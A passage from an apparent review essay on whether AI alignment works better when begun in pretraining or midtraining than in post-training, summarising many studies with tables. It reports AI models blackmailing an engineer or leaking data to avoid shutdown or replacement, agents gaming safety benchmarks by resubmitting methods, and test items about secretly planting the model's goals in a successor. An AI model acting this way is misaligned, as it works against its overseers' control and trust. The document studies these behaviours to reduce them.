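where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the change. Fine-tuning methods usually try to make Δ smaller. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, reduced κ instead, with an optimiser that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. They gave a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, 50 billion tokens of midtraining with this method. It then lost 31 percent less general ability when they fine-tuned it on mathematics than a version with standard midtraining did. The optimiser roughly doubles the cost of each step, but this stage was only about 1 percent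 of the model's training text.

These studies concern the alignment tax more than the difficulty of aligning a model. They show that some heavily pretrained models lose more capability when fine-tuned, and Rofin and colleagues describe such models as quicker both to learn new things and to forget old ones. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, reported that larger models resist change. All of the fine-tuning in these studies was SFT. On-policy reinforcement learning usually changes a model less, so it might do less damage.

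### Fewer human judgements, and automated researchers

The supply of human judgements has become less of a constraint because language models now provide many of the judgements used in post-training, as they did for Olmo 3. But AI judges have biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Human labels have a similar flaw, as Gao and colleagues point out, because people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. Training on more judgements of either kind brings a model closer to the judge's preferences, including the mistaken ones.

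In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner went further and automated the search for training methods as well (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the model's scores on several safety benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and most of their methods trained the small model on text it had written itself.

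The best-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is weak evidence against the idea that each increase in model size requires a new solution.

They disqualified any method that clearly lowered scores on knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following. The check was fairly loose, since a method failed only if the 95 percent confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's. On a test of 1,000 questions, a loss of 5 points could pass. They did not check other abilities, such as programming and work in other languages.

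For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence about who has better ideas. It is more informative about cost, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Starting the agents from the human ideas didn't improve their results.

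In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples, compared with roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3 and over 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The 2,400 examples are not all it takes to align such a model, because the early version had already been through some supervised alignment training and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit. Still, the result suggests that fixing a known, measurable fault in a capable model can take very little data.

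The agents face a similar reward ceiling, because a benchmark is also an imperfect measure that they can over-optimise. When Chen and colleagues gave them only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't generalise. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The approach also can't be used on faults that are too new or too subtle for anyone to have built a test for them.

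## Comparing post-training with alignment begun earlier

If alignment is fragile because developers apply it to a finished model, the same effort should achieve more earlier. A fair test would give the same alignment data to one copy of a model during pretraining and to another copy afterwards, then subject both to the same later training and the same attacks. Most experiments make an easier comparison, between a model that had both early alignment and post-training and a model that had only the post-training. If the model with early alignment turns out safer, the extra data helped, but it might have helped just as much after pretraining.

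### Changing the text a model learns from

One of the first experiments, reported in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), came closer to a fair test than many later ones. The researchers used a classifier to score every sentence in the pretraining text of a 124-million-parameter model, and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. The model learned from all the text, and the researchers later prompted it with the "good" marker. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model pretrained in the ordinary way, and the two did about equally well on tests of ability.

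Fine-tuning ordinary models with the same markers reduced toxicity much less. But the longest fine-tuning run used 1.6 billion tokens of marked text, while the model trained with markers from the start used 3.3 billion. Its advantage may have come partly from more training on marked text.

Maini and colleagues changed the training text for models with 1.7 billion parameters. A language model rewrote moderately harmful web pages so that they explained the harm. For example, a page displaying a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The worst pages became either requests with polite refusals or moral lessons. The team also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a modified search compares several continuations at each step and drops the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

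After nearly identical post-training, which included safety data, every model refused almost all harmful requests. Large differences appeared only when the team went on to fine-tune the models on school mathematics:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6 |
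| The same, with refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0 |
| The same, with warning tags and the modified search | 8.4 |

Keeping only the safest text made the model easier to misuse, which fits the earlier finding that some 4chan text in pretraining made DPO more effective. When the team added the tags only during post-training, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 8 percent when the tags were in the pretraining text. However, the model with early tags also appears to have been trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, so the gap may not be due to timing alone.

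*Beyond Safe Data*, from June 2026, makes a cleaner comparison. Its method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts a short verdict after every passage of up to about 100 words. The verdict marks the passage as safe or names the kind of harm. The team trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model with verdicts in both pretraining and post-training, and another with verdicts only in post-training. The first model recognised 91.2 percent of unsafe answers and the second 80.4 percent, but the first also raised slightly more false alarms.

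Both models resisted attack after fine-tuning on harmless data. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the model with only late verdicts soon stopped checking its answers, while the one with early verdicts mostly continued. Because both models faced the same attack, this is useful evidence for critics of post-training. But the early-verdict model had been trained on verdicts throughout 100 billion tokens of web text, while the other had seen them only in its much smaller post-training set. The gap in recognising unsafe answers also narrowed as model size increased, up to 4 billion parameters.

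The protection also depended on the developer keeping control of the model. In the main tests, the team mixed 30 of its own examples into the attacker's data and made the model begin each answer with a safety check. Without those measures, harmful requests succeeded 79.5 percent of the time after harmful fine-tuning, up from 7 percent, and 20.75 percent of the time after harmless fine-tuning, up from 0. So this form of early alignment doesn't solve the problem for models whose weights anyone can download.

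The same team used an invented medical world to show why clean text isn't enough. Statements about a drug's side effects counted as harmless, and instructions for causing those effects as harmful. A small model that had never read such instructions could work them out by reversing the statements. It gave the instructions 30.6 percent of the time when the team forced the start of its answer, and 43.2 percent of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect nearly eliminated the problem but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. When the team used verdicts instead of removing the mentions, the two attack rates were 7.6 and 2.2 percent, and accuracy was 75.0 percent.

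Tan and colleagues had a stronger model judge a smaller model's attempts to continue passages of web text, then used DPO to train the smaller model on the best and worst attempts. For a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the average safety score from 76.9 to 91.1. A separate run aimed at factual accuracy raised the accuracy score from 42.3 to 57.6. Scores on standard tests of ability rose by 1.5 and 2.9 points, so neither run had an alignment tax on those tests.

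These results are weak evidence for an early start, because the Llama model was already pretrained and DPO is one of the methods the critics object to. The team also trained models from random weights, which scored 85.2 for safety with the original text and 97.5 with the full method. Simple text prediction on passages the teacher had rewritten reached 96.7, so nearly all of the safety gain came from the rewritten text.

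### Whether the earliest start is best

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals, moral lessons and tags from Maini and colleagues' work at different points in a 600-billion-token pretraining run. One model had them from the start, others had them after 20 or 60 percent of the run, and one never had them. Until then, each model trained only on safe text.

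With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20 or 60 percent were usually the safest, both before and after post-training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the models that started at 20 percent did best. Starting with the first token was best mainly when the team used the modified search, perhaps because longer training with the tags made the tag probabilities more reliable. Even with that search, the models that started later resisted computer-optimised prompts better.

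An earlier start also meant more alignment text, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. But the model that started at 60 percent saw well under half as much of this text as the one that saw it throughout, and was often safer. This result is evidence against Aydin and colleagues' proposal to teach values from the first token. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the same text had come after pretraining.

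The model trained with the alignment text throughout did slightly better on seven capability tests than the one trained without it, averaging 37.2 percent compared with 36.1 percent. Most of the difference came from a trivia test, where the scores were 12.7 and 6.0 percent, probably because the rewritten pages contained facts that the safe text lacked.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

People write a lot about AI systems that deceive or overpower their makers. A base model learns from this text, so it may imitate these systems when it acts as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining*, from January 2026, tests this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters.

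The team, led by Geodesic Research in Cambridge, trained four versions on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary text, and another used the same text without documents about AI, which were about 9 percent of the total. The other two used ordinary text with about 1 percent synthetic documents added, such as news articles, research papers and stories about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI behaved well in the documents for one version and badly in those for the other, and the documents explained why it had rejected the alternative.

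To test the models, the team wrote 4,174 questions that each offered a choice between two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every one of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources. It generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. These are the percentages of misaligned choices before post-training:

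| Version | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and their effect carried over to the textbook questions. All four versions then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained with good examples made misaligned choices on 9 percent of article questions, compared with 34 percent for the version trained with ordinary text. The version trained with text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the one trained with ordinary text. This is another case in which bad examples in pretraining seem to have made later correction easier.

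The 25-point gap shows that post-training didn't erase what the model learned from the early documents, but not that alignment training works better early than late. The post-training data included about 150,000 safety conversations and 26,000 safety preference pairs, but these mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users. The test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI, which the early documents covered in detail. Adding examples of the same situations to SFT might have closed much of the gap.

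The team's test of timing suggests that most of the benefit doesn't require starting early. One version of the model was trained on half a billion tokens of good examples in the last 1 percent of its training before SFT. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the version trained on about ten times as many tokens of good examples throughout. Before post-training, the late examples had the larger effect.

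Early alignment had a tax too. After post-training, the scores on some of the seven tests of ability were:

| Good examples added | Average of seven tests | Science questions (ARC Easy) | Physical common sense (PIQA) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49 | 85 | 66 | 53 |
| Throughout | 45 | 74 | 55 | 51 |
| In midtraining only | 47 | 83 | 58 | 47 |
| In the last 1 percent | 47 | 83 | 63 | 47 |

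The team calls the tax "minimal", and an average loss of 2 to 4 points is fairly small. But the version with good examples throughout lost 11 points on each of two tests. Some of this could be chance, since the cost of pretraining limited the team to one run of each version.

### Explaining the examples in advance

Adding documents during midtraining is much cheaper than adding them during pretraining, because the developer can start from an existing base model. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to teach a model its specification, a document that describes how the model should behave and why. The model first trains on many synthetic texts that discuss the specification, and SFT then teaches it to act accordingly.

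In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specifications that justified the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One based them on a preference for affordable things and the other on a preference for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on texts about each specification, then gave both copies identical SFT on the cheese preferences. The copy trained on the affordability texts then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

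Bayes' rule gives a useful picture of this. Let A and B be the two possible values and D the fine-tuning data:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The cheese preferences are equally likely under either value, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds stay as they were after midtraining. A language model doesn't carry out this calculation, but the formula suggests that midtraining should matter most when more than one value could explain the later examples.

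Li and colleagues then tried a more serious problem. In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The SFT data contained only short conversations with no tools. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent took a harmful action:

| Model | Starting rate | SFT with written reasoning | Midtraining and SFT |
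|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

The content of the specification also mattered. With bare rules, Qwen 2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20 percent of cases. More detailed rules reduced this to 12 percent, and explanations of the values behind the rules reduced it to 2 percent.

With midtraining, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer SFT examples to reach a given level of safety. That figure excludes the 41 million tokens of midtraining documents, so it doesn't compare the methods at equal amounts of total training. On Qwen 3, SFT alone nearly matched midtraining when given enough examples with written reasoning, and both methods brought the rate of unsafe behavior close to zero. For that model, midtraining reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed but may not have achieved anything that later training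 couldn't.

### What worked for Claude

Anthropic has used similar methods on its commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's explanation is that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so in agentic tasks the models fell back on what they had learned about AI characters in pretraining.

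The team trained models on stories about AI systems that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the improvement from constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and combining the two kinds of training gave a better result.

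Ordinary chat training worked at least as well on a related set of tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average. Training on about 30 million tokens of situations similar to the tests, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The best dataset had 3 million tokens and showed the assistant giving careful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. Although it contained no situations like those in the tests, it reduced the rate to about 1 percent, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

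These chat datasets were all used late in training, yet their results ranged from 15 percent to about 1 percent, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step where Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the rate was 19 percent.

Documents still taught facts about the constitution better than questions and answers did. Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats by converting sets of documents into questions and answers and training separate models on each format. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. This suggests that some of midtraining's benefit comes from its document format, which a developer could in principle use at other stages.

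### An effect that faded after reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports an attempt to repeat the *Alignment Pretraining* result on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. Starting from an ordinary base model, the researchers trained one version on 230,000 of the Geodesic team's documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of Geodesic's documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three versions then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

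The versions ranked in the expected order on the original two-choice questions, but the differences were smaller than in the Geodesic experiments, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The harm from the bad examples also tended to disappear as reasoning training continued.

The seven chat tests included deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's rules of conduct. The versions with good and bad examples scored similarly on five of them. The version with good examples did better on blackmail, and the one with bad examples did better on concern for people's wellbeing. Both scored at least as well as the version with neither on every test, so training on any text about alignment may have helped more than training on examples of good conduct in particular.

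The three versions didn't differ significantly when averaged over the agentic tests, which covered secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks. All three also had similar scores in science and programming, so there was no measurable alignment tax.

OpenAI calls the results preliminary. The team used one kind of document, didn't mix in other text, and left out the safety training that would normally follow. Leaving out that training isolates the effect of midtraining, but it also removes the later examples that, in Li and colleagues' experiments, got models to act on what they knew of a specification. The finding is strong evidence that these documents don't align a reasoning model by themselves. It is weaker evidence about documents that explain a specification and are followed by matching SFT.

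### Contradicted by 164 examples

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) included the later examples and varied what those examples taught. Their main task, from September 2026, is set in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which ranks crews by qualifications and how recently they worked, or choose the cheapest crew.

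The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters. One copy was midtrained on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on as many about clerks who maximise profit. After general instruction training, both learned the task from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimising the price led to the same choice of crew. In tests where the two conflicted, the copy trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the other chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. As in the cheese experiment, midtraining determined which rule the model followed when the examples were consistent with both.

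Next the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with cases that contradicted the midtraining. The charter-trained copy then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the profit-trained copy chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time. The result was fairly consistent across smaller models and different amounts of midtraining. When the team asked the charter-trained copies about their values in conversation, however, the one trained with contradictory examples endorsed the charter about as often as the one trained without them, so their answers would not have revealed the change in behavior.

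The 2 percent figure makes midtraining look weaker than it was. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so all the fine-tuning evidence about motive favoured profit. In terms of Bayes' rule, the odds moved from 9 to 1 in favour of the charter to about 7 to 1 against, which is a reasonable response to consistent new evidence.

Another mixture, in which 10 percent of the examples favoured the charter, 10 percent favoured profit, and the rest fit both, gave a more troubling result for midtraining. Most of the effect of midtraining disappeared, even though a learner choosing between the two motives should have kept its original preference because the new evidence cancelled out. The models may have learned instead that clerks follow no consistent principle. Real post-training data comes from many sources and surely contains similar contradictions.

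Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't teach. The midtraining documents covered all seven charter rules that can decide between crews. In this experiment every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but only five of the seven rules ever decided the outcome. Models learned those five whether or not they had been midtrained on the documents. On the other two, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 percent, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26 to 37 percent.

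Even this gain came partly from worked examples in the documents. When the team replaced documents that demonstrated the two rules with ones that only described them, the gain shrank in both models. In a second setting, models were trained on documents about an invented version of Python and then trained to use four of its rules. As this later training progressed, they used four other rules from the documents less often.

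Replacing SFT with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. The team used a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the tasks again didn't distinguish the charter from profit. The charter documents raised adherence to the charter by 34 points after SFT, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without a chain of thought, when the models with and without the documents both mostly chose profit. With a chain of thought, the documents gave a moderate gain that shrank slightly during training. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but then picked the cheaper crew.

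Most of these conditions had a single training run, and an invented shipping office leaves out much of what matters in alignment. Baines and colleagues also used published methods, and they expect leading developers to have better ones.

### Whether timing is the cause

The experiments with the most informative contrasts differed in four ways:

| Study | Largest model | Early material | Later training | Test compared with the early material |
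|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters | Rewritten pages, refusals and tags | Safety training, then mathematics | Close: harmful requests |
| *Beyond Safe Data* | 4 billion | Safety verdicts in web text | SFT with verdicts, then attacks | Close: harmful requests |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9 billion | Documents about AI conduct | SFT and DPO, mostly on other safety topics | Very close: the same or similar situations |
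| Li and colleagues | 32 billion | Texts explaining a specification | SFT on matching conversations | Further away: agentic tasks |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude models | Constitution documents and stories | SFT, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Further away: agentic tasks |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | Documents about AI conduct | Reasoning training without safety data | From very close to far away |
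| Baines and colleagues | 110 billion | Documents about a charter | Examples that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete | Close: the same task |

Later training fits the pattern better than model size or distance from the training data. The effects of early training lasted well when later training reinforced them and poorly when it contradicted them. When later training was about something else, the effects lasted on nearby questions, but there was no consistent effect on distant ones. Model size doesn't explain the pattern by itself, since midtraining worked well on 32-billion-parameter models and on Claude. Distance doesn't either, because Li and colleagues found large effects on tasks unlike their training data, while Baines and colleagues lost the effect on the task they had trained.

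The type of document probably matters too. OpenAI and the Geodesic team used the same collection of documents about various fictional AI systems. The documents whose effects carried over to agentic tasks explained the principles the model itself was supposed to follow. No experiment has given models trained on each type the same later training, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the documents.

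These results support using early alignment in addition to post-training, but they give much less support to the claim that alignment is weak because it starts late. Midtraining also adjusts a finished base model, so if its successes are evidence about timing, they suggest that the end of pretraining isn't too late. In the two experiments that compared starting points before post-training, later starts did as well as the earliest one, or nearly as well, with much less material.

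Late training can also produce the broad improvements that critics expect only from early training. Training Claude on the 3 million tokens of ethical advice did this, and so did OpenAI's reinforcement learning on difficult conversations. OpenAI's training also seemed to limit emergent misalignment, which the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* did not prevent.

The best evidence for starting alignment early comes from small models, in which safety lessons from pretraining survived further fine-tuning better than lessons added later. This is an advantage for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. But the models with early safety training were also trained on far more safety material, so the advantage may come from quantity rather than timing. Separating the two effects would require training a finished model to predict the same web text, with the same safety verdicts attached,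 and then repeating the fine-tuning.

Of the early options, the later one also takes less compute. Each full training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 processor-hours, while the version trained on its documents last needed only 1 billion extra tokens on an existing model, less than a five-hundredth of the total. A developer who finds a mistake in the specification can repeat that last stage in a small fraction of the time needed to pretrain the model again.
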